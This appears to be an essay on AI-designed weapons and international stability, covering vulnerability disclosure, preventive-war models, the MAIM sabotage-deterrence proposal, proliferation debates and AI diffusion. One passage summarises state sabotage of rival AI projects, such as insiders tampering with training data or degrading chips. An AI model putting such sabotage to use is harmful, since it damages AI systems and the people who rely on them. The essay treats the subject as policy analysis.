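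The owner of an AI-designed weapon would worry most about copying if the weapon were software, since the victim may be able to recover it from its own computers and use it against the attacker. An attacker whose own systems had the same weakness would want to repair them before attacking, but others might notice a sudden wave of repairs and take it as a warning.

### Telling the defenders

The holder can instead report the flaw to people who can repair it. A repair takes the weapon away from the holder, but also from everyone else who has found the same flaw or would have found it later. The Atlantic Council recommends that the United States consider "burning" malicious actors' capabilities as a strategy.

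The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a software flaw for its own operations or report it to the software's maker. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel write in *After the Flood* (2026) that some flaws were so dangerous that even the government's hackers at the National Security Agency wanted to report them. Healey and Daniel argue that the process now needs to change because AI is finding so many flaws.

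Disclosure makes sense when the repair is worth more to the holder than the weapon. In the example above, the weapon is worth 5.2 with one rival and 4.3 with twenty. If each use brings retaliation that does 3 units of harm, these values fall to about 2.3 and 1.3. The benefit of a repair grows with every rival that might find the flaw and use it against the holder. More searching by others can therefore push a holder towards disclosure as well as towards attack, and a holder that depends heavily on the vulnerable software and fears retaliation will lean towards disclosure. AI companies have particularly strong reasons to disclose, because their customers use the same software and the companies do not fight wars. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses they had found.

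People who can install repairs quickly gain most from the disclosure of a flaw. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30% of published flaws were still unrepaired after a month. During that month, a published repair also helps attackers, because they can use AI to work out the flaw from it. Bagnall concludes that it has become more important for everyone to install repairs at the same time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that AI will expose organisations that have spent little on security because they assumed nobody would bother to attack them. Disclosing a flaw may leave such an organisation worse off.

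Telling selected defenders first can reduce this problem. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a group of companies early access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Lawfare argues that such access gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get similar models. But repairing flaws takes far more work than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that only 126 of more than 23,000 Glasswing findings had led to entries in the public catalogue of flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) counts more than 100,000 flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and describes a series of outages that hurried repairs may have caused.

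It is also unclear how many real weapons these repairs destroy. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds that attackers were not using the additional flaws Glasswing companies discovered with AI, and that the number of zero-day attacks on the companies' products has not changed. Before the project began, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so it is too early to expect much change. The companies also see only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in that period.

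## Why suspicion of a secret programme can lead to preventive attack

Premise 5 can also be true because of what rivals do. A government that suspects a rival of secretly developing a weapon may attack before the weapon is ready, even if the suspicion is wrong. Such a preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to a strike that seems imminent.

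### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree about who would win ought to prefer a deal. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80% chance of beating its neighbour Weakville in a war. If they were arguing over something worth 100 and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won, Strongland could expect 70 from a war and Weakville 10. Any split that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 would therefore leave both better off than fighting.

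The essay takes two explanations for war between rational states from James Fearon's 1995 paper "Rationalist Explanations for War". First, states know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and have reason to bluff. Second, they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. The essay argues that both problems, especially the second, create a significant risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence.

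The commitment problem is worst when the balance of power is about to change. Suppose the prize is worth 100 in each of two years, and the winner of a war keeps it for both. Strongland would win 80% of the time this year but only 20% of the time next year. If it fights now, it can expect 80% of 200, minus 10 for the war, or 150. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year Weakville could expect 70 from fighting, so Strongland could keep at most 30 without a war. Waiting brings at most 130 in total, so Strongland attacks.

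Both would do better than in a war now if Weakville handed over everything this year and 60 next year. Strongland would get 160, and Weakville would get 40 instead of the 30 it could expect from war. But Strongland knows that Weakville will be strong enough next year to demand 70. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that if the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the rising state is "certain to want to renege". If Strongland's chance of winning fell only to 60%, it could still keep up to 70 next year, so there would be no reason to fight.

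Powell finds the same basic mechanism behind pre-emptive attacks. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme case, because it could produce a very large shift in the balance of power in months.

### When a rival can see the arming

The example takes the shift in power as given, but most large and rapid shifts happen because a government decides to arm. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts Japan and West Germany in the 1980s with Iran. The first two grew quickly compared with the United States but didn't build powerful armed forces, and Washington never considered them security threats. Iran was not rising economically, but a nuclear weapon would have transformed its position. AI is harder to classify, since a data centre that a company builds for ordinary business can also change the military balance.

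If arming is a choice, other states can deter it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model a state that may arm and a rival that may attack it first. New weapons take time to build, so they arrive only in the next period. Arming does not pay if

δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k

where

- w(1) is what the state can obtain in the next period if it has the new weapons,
- w(0) is what it can obtain without them,
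- δ is how much it values the next period compared with this one, and
- k is the cost of arming.

Suppose w(1) is 80, w(0) is 20 and δ is 0.9. The new weapons are then worth 54, so the state wants them if they cost 10. Its rival wants to prevent this if a preventive war would destroy less than 54. If the war would destroy more, the rival accepts the new weapons and there is peace.

Now suppose the war would destroy only 30 and the rival can see everything. The state knows that if it armed, its rival would attack before the weapons were ready, and it would have spent 10 only to get a war. It therefore doesn't arm, and the rival has no reason to attack. The commitment problem doesn't lead to war in this case because the threat of attack deters the state from arming.

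### When the arming is hidden

A state that can hide its work may try to present its rival with a fait accompli. If the rival detects arming with probability p, the state still decides against it when

(1 − p) × δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k

In the example, this is true if the rival has at least an 81% chance of detecting the programme, so peace doesn't require perfect surveillance. Below 81%, neither side can settle on a predictable policy. If the rival attacked only when it had evidence, the state would arm. But if the state always armed, the rival would attack without waiting for evidence, which would make arming pointless. So the state sometimes arms, and the rival sometimes attacks without evidence.

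Writing G for the gain from new weapons (54 here) and C for what a preventive war destroys, the formulas of Debs and Monteiro give the chance that the state arms as

1 / [p + (1 − p) × G/C]

and the chance that a rival with no evidence attacks anyway as

1 − k / [(1 − p) × G]

With the illustrative figures above, the results are:

| Chance of detection | What war destroys | State arms | Rival attacks without evidence | War | Share of wars against a state that was not arming |
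|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 71% | 63% | 76% | 24% |
| 75% | 30 | 83% | 26% | 72% | 6% |
| 90% | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | None |
| 50% | 10 | 31% | 63% | 69% | 63% |

Better detection makes war less likely and mistaken wars rarer. When war is less destructive, however, a larger share of wars are mistaken. If a preventive war destroys 10 instead of 30, the state arms much less often because its rival has more reason to attack. But the rival attacks without evidence just as often as before, so most of its wars are now against a state that was not arming. In a longer version of the model, Debs and Monteiro similarly find that preventive wars are more likely to be mistaken when they stop the target from arming for more years.

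The longer version also shows why paying the state not to arm can fail. The payments give its rival a new reason for war, since disarming the state by force would end the need to pay. Such a bargain can fail even if both sides care a great deal about the future, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma enough concern for the future made restraint possible.

A rougher calculation shows that a frightened government may need little evidence to attack. If launching a strike would do the government 10 units of harm and facing an armed rival would do it 100, a strike that is sure to work is worthwhile once the chance that the rival is arming exceeds 10%. If the strike works only half the time, that chance must exceed 20%. This calculation treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. In the formal model, a rival that expects to be attacked on mere suspicion has less reason to arm, because the attack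 may come before its new weapons are ready.

### Iraq and Iran

Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear weapons programme, but he didn't. The United States was far stronger than Iraq and expected an easy victory, and in the model a state is most tempted to attack on weak evidence under those conditions. Saddam had reason to leave some doubt because he also wanted to deter Iran, as he later told an American interrogator.

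The Iraq war fits the model imperfectly. According to Kocher, the political scientist David Lake objected that almost everyone in the administration was convinced Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, so uncertainty didn't drive the decision. One of Kocher's readers objected, on the contrary, that officials had been told before the war that Iraq had no such weapons. Lake's point is a problem for the model as written, in which a state that isn't arming never produces false evidence of arming. In 2003 the American government misread evidence such as Iraqi purchases of aluminium tubes. The possibility of such mistakes makes the danger greater than in the model, since better surveillance can also produce more material to misread. The invasion also cost far more than its planners expected, so the 10 in the rough calculation was a bad guess.

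International inspectors had watched much of Iran's nuclear activity for years, including its uranium enrichment, and the government denied wanting a bomb. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States attacked the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Years of threats had not deterred Iran from enriching uranium even though inspectors could see it, which counts against the idea that visibility prevents war. A defender of the model could reply that enrichment was only a step towards a weapon, and that Iran could hide the last steps.

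A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was up to two years. According to the IAEA, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the attacks, and inspectors could no longer confirm where this uranium was. The strikes therefore destroyed equipment but also made Iran's later activity harder to detect, which in the model makes another war more likely.

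### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* applies this kind of deterrence to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would let a rival build a vastly more capable AI, because the rival could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore disable the project first. Since each side knows this, neither dares to openly bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers.

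A state would escalate in steps, starting by spying on a rival's developers. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for example by bribing insiders to tamper with training data or by making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might mistake an attack for a bug. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

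They also doubt that a state could protect its project. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building one above ground, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Other proposals include building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and making clear in advance how each side would escalate.

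The fear behind MAIM has historical precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries became nuclear powers.

### Knowing when to act

MAIM resembles the visible case in Debs and Monteiro's model, so it works only if rivals can tell that a project has become dangerous. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the objection that there is no clear red line. A nuclear launch is a single event, but AI research speeds up gradually as machines take over more of it. A state could add chips and lengthen its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step would seem to justify an attack.

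A later defence of MAIM by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, covered in Delaney's review, gives two replies to this objection. The first is that a threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly when it applies. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is still more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. The second is that gradual escalation can show where the threshold is, since a worried state would begin with small acts of sabotage and leave time to negotiate. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections rather than rely on spies alone.

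These replies work fairly well for a large training project that lasts months, but much less well for a secret weapons programme, because the rival may not know there is anything to warn about. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, but this is true only of large ones, and weapons research can take place inside a declared site.

Debs and Monteiro's condition suggests that this kind of research would also be unusually hard to deter, because a state that already has the chips and the AI model spends little extra to start looking for weapons. If the cost of arming in the example falls from 10 to 1, the rival needs a 98% chance of detecting the work to deter it, up from 81%. Few intelligence services could detect it that reliably when it takes place alongside ordinary computing in the same building.

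MAIM also depends on AI progress taking months or years. Delaney points out that China could miss a very fast American advance, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. Delaney also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so they could misinterpret even good intelligence.

Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and Delaney acknowledges that the last two affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

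MAIM also makes it hard to decide how secure AI projects should be. One policy Delaney lists for supporters of MAIM is to leave AI projects unprotected against the most capable spies, so that rivals can see what is happening and sabotage it without missiles. But spies who can read a developer's messages may also be able to steal its models. Hendrycks and colleagues want strong protection of models against terrorists and other rogue actors, and it is hard to see how a company could let Chinese intelligence into its systems while keeping everyone else out.

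### Reasons to doubt a war over AI

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why states might not fight over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing its data centres would be more likely to work, but the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless.

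In the rough calculation, the nuclear risk makes a strike much harder to justify. Suppose a strike still means a loss of 10 but also has a 10% chance of starting a war that would mean a loss of 500. The expected loss is then 60, so a government would have to be more than 60% sure that its rival was building the weapon. If the strike had only a 50% chance of working, it would not be justified even if the government were certain.

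RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a similar conclusion from political analysis in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examine three scenarios and judge that preventive war is unlikely, though more likely if a state is trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than if it is trying to stop someone else from gaining one. One plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly would be stronger and could expect an easier war, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003. If so, the greatest danger may be that the leader attacks a rival that is about to catch up.

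A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less tempting. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) summarises the study as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may prepare for it better but may also be more willing to fight over it.

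Peace is insecure if it depends on states doubting that AI will bring world domination, because that doubt can disappear quickly. Donald Trump, in a post that Rendall and colleagues quote, has already declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A rival could worry about a president who holds that view without sharing it. But a nuclear risk would look worthwhile only to a state that believed AI would bring world domination next year, which is a much stronger belief than that AI matters.

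Rendall and colleagues think states might take that risk if they expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. They compare it to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted some danger of nuclear war. They also warn about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could turn the existing dispute over the island into a war, even if neither side would have started one over a data centre. On present evidence, this seems a more likely route to war than a deliberate strike on a suspected weapons programme. Covert sabotage is more likely than either, because it is cheap and deniable and states already do it.

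### How a leading state could reassure others

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could avoid a preventive attack if it were about to gain overwhelming power through AI. They define restraint as the United States not threatening other countries' survival, even when it easily could. This is what the rising state has to promise in the commitment problem, and the promise is hard to make believable for the same reason.

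Spending money to show good intentions doesn't work well, because a state that planned to dominate others would have even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war, so it would spend just as much and wait. Public promises constrain a state only if someone can punish it for breaking them, and a state with a decisive advantage might not care about its reputation. Even if today's leaders are sincere, their successors may not be, or the same leaders may behave differently once they have that much power.

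A penalty that a state could avoid by keeping its word would be more convincing. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, with the host expected to seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But the penalty would have to be larger than the gain from domination, which might be enormous, and an aggressor with very advanced AI might take the chips back.

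The most reliable guarantee would be AI that refused to help attack other countries, whoever asked, but developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Even a model that refused to design weapons might still do general research that someone else could turn into a weapon. Rivals would also need proof that the models they knew about had this limit and that there were no secret models without it. The second is harder to prove, and a country suspected of running a secret programme would need to prove it.

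Patell and Guest also suggest changes to American law. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill, which never passed, covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a surprise attack with automated weapons might meet neither condition. Congress could also tighten the rules that let a president tell only a few of its members about a covert operation. But new rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that such weapons were coming, and so increase the suspicion they were meant to reduce.

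Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain, as real governments would be. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that it would then use it to destroy the rival. Multiplied together, these give a 12.5% chance of destruction, just above the 10% that justified a strike in the first calculation. If reassurance halves only the last figure, the total falls to about 6%, and a strike is no longer justified. Imperfect promises could therefore prevent a war, although they would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power.

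Some researchers would rather reduce the damage that a rival's AI could do. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing MAIM's threats with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead in the race. Suppose such preparations cut the harm a state expects from an armed rival from 100 to 40, and a strike would do the state 10 units of harm. The state would then have to put the chance that its rival has a secret programme at 25%, instead of 10%, before a strike was worthwhile.

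This approach conflicts with MAIM in one respect. Hardening a data centre against attack makes it more resilient, but it also looks like a way to protect a project that others would want to stop. Vaccine factories, backup power and well-maintained water systems don't have this problem, because they protect a country's people without making it easier to threaten people elsewhere.

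## Whether more holders of advanced AI make the world more or less stable

According to Premise 6, each new holder of advanced AI adds to the danger. This follows if the number of holders doesn't change how likely each one is to attack. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether the spread of nuclear weapons adds to the danger in this way, and some of the reasons for optimism don't apply when the weapon is secret.

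### Waltz and Sagan on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that more nuclear states would probably make the world more peaceful. Governments sometimes gamble on a conventional war because even the loser's suffering is limited, but in a war between nuclear states they can't be sure of surviving. Leaders don't need a precise estimate of the other side's arsenal to see that losing two cities or ten would be a disaster, so they become cautious, and weak states have the most reason for caution. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* reports that Waltz later expected Iraq to be more cautious with nuclear weapons than without them.

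Waltz did not claim this for every weapon. If nuclear weapons made attacking more effective, he wrote, they would make war more likely, "the more so the more widely they spread". Nuclear missiles can punish an attacker without defeating the attacker's missiles, so a newer missile doesn't make an older one useless. The battleship Dreadnought, by contrast, made older battleships obsolete in 1906. Waltz made an exception for a breakthrough in missile defence. An AI-designed weapon that could disarm a rival would be the same kind of exception, so his reasoning counts against spreading it.

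Waltz's optimism also depended on a slow pace. Only seven states had nuclear weapons after 35 years, and he thought gradual spread "better than no spread and better than rapid spread" because new owners need time to learn the limits of what they have. But AI abilities spread in months or a few years, and a hidden weapon doesn't make rivals cautious because they don't know it exists.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan take opposite sides on whether more nuclear states make the world more stable. Sagan's chapter, "More Will Be Worse", lists three requirements for stable deterrence. A state must not start a preventive war while its rival is still building nuclear weapons, both sides need forces that can survive a first strike, and nobody may fire a weapon by accident or without authority. Waltz expects governments to meet these requirements because it is in their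 interest. Sagan objects that armed forces operate the weapons, and that large organisations follow routines, settle for the first acceptable option and pursue their own goals. He argues that officers are especially inclined to favour preventive war, because their training emphasises decisive attacks that follow their own plans, and they leave the aftermath to politicians. Firm civilian control can correct this, but many new nuclear states lack it.

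Secrecy makes Sagan's objection stronger, because few outsiders know enough about a hidden programme to challenge the people running it. AI advisers might reduce the errors that come from routine, but they would still work towards the organisation's goals.

The historical record can't settle the dispute. Seventy-seven years have passed since a second state tested an atomic bomb, and no two nuclear states have fought a nuclear war. But if the risk of such a war were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would still be 46%. Sagan compares the Cold War to walking across thin ice, and one successful crossing is little evidence that others can repeat it.

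### Close rivals and first strikes

The main argument that the spread of advanced AI is stabilising is that nobody has a usable lead when rivals are close. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, a defender that is only slightly behind can often finish its defence in time. But rivals may not stay close. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio increases, and after a sudden leap the first developer could take everything.

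For example, suppose a follower is always two months behind. If AI ability doubles every six months, the leader is about 26% more capable. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same gap makes the leader four times as capable. So a lag that was harmless before an intelligence explosion could be dangerous during one.

Another hope is that many AIs would jointly stop an aggressor. A reader of Herd's essay imagined a hundred AGIs held by governments, companies and rich individuals, none controlling more than half of total power, and preferably no more than 20%. Any of them might be able to destroy everything, but the other 99 would prevent it. They would also know enough about each other to predict who would win a war, so the weaker side would give way without fighting.

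Herd replied that such a world would probably not last more than a few years. Self-improving AIs could keep inventing new weapons, and Herd thinks physics makes it much easier to blow things up than to build things that resist being blown up. An attacker could also hide its identity, or frame one rival so that another would attack that rival. Herd's argument is stronger on secret weapons, because the reader's proposal assumes near-perfect information, which others would not have about a secret programme.

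Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a danger that can arise with only two holders of a weapon. In the scenario Bostrom calls "safe first strike", whichever nuclear power attacks first can destroy the other's arsenal and escape retaliation. Each side then has a reason to attack first, for fear that the other will, even if both would prefer peace. Submarines and hardened silos have largely spared the real nuclear powers this problem, but a future weapon may allow no equivalent protection.

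Waltz agrees about what would happen in that situation. He wrote that if two countries could each destroy the other's forces in one surprise blow, both would be encouraged to attack. He and Bostrom therefore disagree mostly about which weapons are likely to exist.

More holders can make this fear worse. If a government thinks each rival has a 5% chance of being about to strike, it sees a 5% risk of attack with one rival and about 34% with eight, assuming the chances are independent. However, if the government struck one of the eight first, seven would remain, so its attack would also be less likely to remove the threat.

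### Why both sides can be right

How adding holders affects stability depends on how large a lead an attacker needs to succeed. In this illustration, with invented figures, each holder has a 2% chance of attempting a secret attack in any year. The holders' progress is spread evenly at random over twelve months, so the most advanced could be almost a year ahead of the least advanced.

Suppose first that an attacker must be at least a month ahead of everyone else, so only the leader can succeed. With n holders, the yearly risk of a successful attack is

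0.02 × (11/12)^n

If the leader is at least a month ahead, moving it back by one month still leaves it in front, and all n holders then fall within eleven months instead of twelve. Each holder has an 11/12 chance of falling within those eleven months, so the probability that the leader is at least a month ahead is (11/12)^n. The average lead shrinks as more holders join, from four months with two holders to 1.2 months with nine and less than four days with a hundred.

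If an attack needs no lead at all, every holder can succeed, and the yearly risk is

1 − 0.98^n

The table also includes an intermediate case, in which an attacker can succeed if it is no more than a month behind the leader. About n/12 holders besides the leader are that close, so the risk is roughly 1 − 0.98^(1 + n/12).

| What a successful attacker needs | 2 holders | 9 holders | 100 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
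| A lead of at least one month | 1.7% | 0.9% | Almost nothing |
| To be no more than one month behind the leader | 2.3% | 3.5% | 17% |
| No particular position | 4% | 17% | 87% |

When an attacker needs a lead, more holders make the world safer. When it doesn't, they make the world much more dangerous.

A long detection delay can move the world from the top row to the bottom one. Suppose an attack takes a month longer to prepare than the defence against it. If rivals notice the work immediately, the attacker needs a one-month lead. Each month of secrecy reduces the necessary lead by a month, so a holder one month behind the leader can succeed after two hidden months, and a holder a year behind can succeed after thirteen. Biopreparat stayed hidden for about fifteen years, so a thirteen-month delay is plausible.

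Faster detection reduces the risk from existing holders and can also turn a new holder from an extra threat into a check on the leader. Even then, small yearly risks accumulate. A risk of 0.9% a year comes to about 17% over twenty years, the same as the risk in a single year with nine holders when no lead is needed. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) makes a similar point about the nuclear debate, which it calls unfair because Waltz has to be right every time, while Sagan has to be right only once.

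### What the illustration leaves out

The formulas treat holders as independent, but a single crisis could tempt many of them to attack at once. In the extreme case, where every holder attacks in the same 2% of years and no lead is needed, the yearly risk is 2% regardless of the number of holders. Holders that rely on copies of the same AI model may also get the same advice. Holders also copy each other's methods, which should keep leads shorter than if they progressed independently, unless AI research accelerates so much that the leader gets further ahead.

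Fear of retaliation could lower each holder's 2% chance. If that fell to 0.2%, a hundred holders who needed no lead would still create a risk of 18% a year. It would have to fall to 0.04% to bring the total down to the 4% that two holders create. The threat of retaliation might restrain most governments that much, but not groups with nothing to lose.

Coalitions help more, especially by sharing warnings. If each rival has an independent 20% chance of noticing a secret programme in its first month, eight rivals who share what they learn have an 83% chance of discovering it that month. Extra holders of advanced AI could therefore shorten the time it takes to detect a secret programme, as well as the leader's lead.

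Sharing the work of stopping an attacker is harder. Waltz observed that when there are many great powers, states are often unsure who threatens whom and who should respond, so each may leave the problem to others. He also argued that small nuclear forces do not add up to a large one, because a state that fires its weapons to defend an ally risks its own destruction. A coalition of AI holders could face both problems.

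The assumption that matters most may be that all holders are similar. If there are instead two leading powers and 98 holders more than a year behind, the 98 do nothing to shrink the gap between the two leaders, because only a nearly equal rival can do that. The risk is then still 1.7% when an attack needs a lead, but it is 87% when no lead is needed, because all hundred can attack. Spreading AI to much weaker holders therefore adds potential attackers without reducing the leader's lead.

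### Limiting the spread

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep a balance between the superpowers while excluding "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states). They think that threats of sabotage can restrain a superpower but that rogue actors are less predictable, so governments should limit their capabilities. They call the combination the Multipolar Strategy. It avoids the problem of the 98 weak holders because it preserves a capable rival for each leader and keeps others from acquiring advanced AI.

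They propose three kinds of control. The first would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Tamper-evident cameras could watch the chips between visits, and officials would confirm the disposal of old ones. The second would protect the files of powerful models from theft. The third would require AI companies to block malicious requests, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens.

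Hendrycks and colleagues focus on chips because they are physical objects, and because computing power predicts a model's ability well. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. But the amount of computing power needed for a particular dangerous ability could still change.

Nuclear weapons also show how much effort such controls can take. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that enforcing nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium.

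Governments also had priorities other than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Waltz notes that in 1980 President Carter approved shipments of nuclear fuel to India even though India refused to put all its nuclear sites under safeguards. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States also offered military aid to Pakistan, although Pakistan would not promise to refrain from nuclear tests. Both countries later built arsenals. A government that wanted an ally's help against China or Russia could make similar compromises over AI chips.

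*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

### The monopolist as a secret developer

Whoever enforces limits on AI keeps the abilities that others give up, and could use them to develop weapons in secret. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues that the central authority is often the source of risk. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, yet safety laws usually exempt a government's own military and the companies that work closely with it. For example, the Soviet Union was one of the three governments formally responsible for administering the Biological Weapons Convention while it ran Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme.

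A true monopolist would have no equal to detect its work or retaliate. In the illustration, a single holder with a 2% chance of attacking each year creates half the risk of two holders when no lead is needed. But this calculation counts only attacks. A monopolist might get its way by threats alone, and it could monitor everyone to prevent rivals from emerging. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that many people's greatest fear about AI is a totalitarian world government that nobody could escape.

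Bostrom's 2019 paper shows how far such control might go. It describes a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device that continuously uploads encrypted video and audio for computers to interpret. Bostrom discusses this as a way to stop individuals from using a weapon that anyone could make, but it would do little to stop the government that ran the system from using one.

Under a monopoly on advanced AI, people would have to rely on the goodwill of the owner and every successor, with no way to enforce a promise. This is a serious objection even if a monopoly would prevent wars and, as a defender could argue, make its owner so rich that it could give everyone a comfortable life at little cost.

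Buterin's alternative is "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and differential defensive acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. He expects the two aims to support each other, because free societies do best when defence is easy, while hard defence would probably lead to conflict and then rule by the strongest. He also criticises people who want to spread AI but neglect defence, because in a world that favours attackers, someone could pose as a protector and take permanent control.

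His main example is an imagined pandemic in 2042. Air filters and ventilation are already running everywhere, and software updates let pocket air testers recognise the new virus within a day of its sequencing. About 60% of people wear masks when the tester finds the virus and stay home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak. For example, if each case would normally infect four people, filters that halve transmission would bring this down to two. If the 60% who take precautions infect nobody, the average would fall to 0.8 and the disease would die out.

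The approach works less well for other weapons. Better filters and software would make many attacks less harmful, but they would not stop a missile shield from undermining a nuclear deterrent. A defender also has to cover every field an attacker might choose, as Tyre's argument about avenues of attack suggests. Even within one field, a group that can make one pathogen may be able to release several.

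Buterin considers lack of time the most convincing criticism. Critics from the AI safety community told him that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which would leave too little time to build defences. He first proposes legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, to give them a reason to secure it. If that isn't enough, he would support creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies, at least one of them not connected to the military, signed a permit each week. The permit would cover every device at once, so nobody could shut down a rival's chips while keeping their own running.

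A lock built into chips that lets its holders stop AI is also a form of central control, but it is safer than a monopoly because they can't use the AI themselves. However, a state with a secret stock of chips made without the lock could gain a lead while everyone else waited, so a pause would depend on finding those chips.

Buterin has since gone further in the other direction, ForkLog reports, by proposing "forced diffusion", which means deliberately spreading control over technology through measures such as abolishing non-compete agreements. Engineers could then take their knowledge to rival companies, which would help competitors keep up. But it would also help more people gain dangerous abilities unless defences spread just as fast.

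### How AI spreads now

Training the best model becomes more expensive over time, while reproducing any given ability becomes cheaper. Helen Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a task can go from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a high-end gaming chip in only a couple of years. As a hypothetical example, if an ability cost $1 billion to reproduce at first and the cost fell by two thirds each year, it would cost about $37 million after three years and $4 million after five.

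Rules based on training costs can therefore become outdated quickly. Buterin gives the example of SB-1047, a California bill that would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek then trained its V3 model, which was close to the best available, for about $6 million. This figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but someone who copies a published method does not have to repeat that work.

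In late 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are mostly Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. They are further behind the strongest unreleased models. Someone who already has enough chips could close either gap very quickly by stealing a model.

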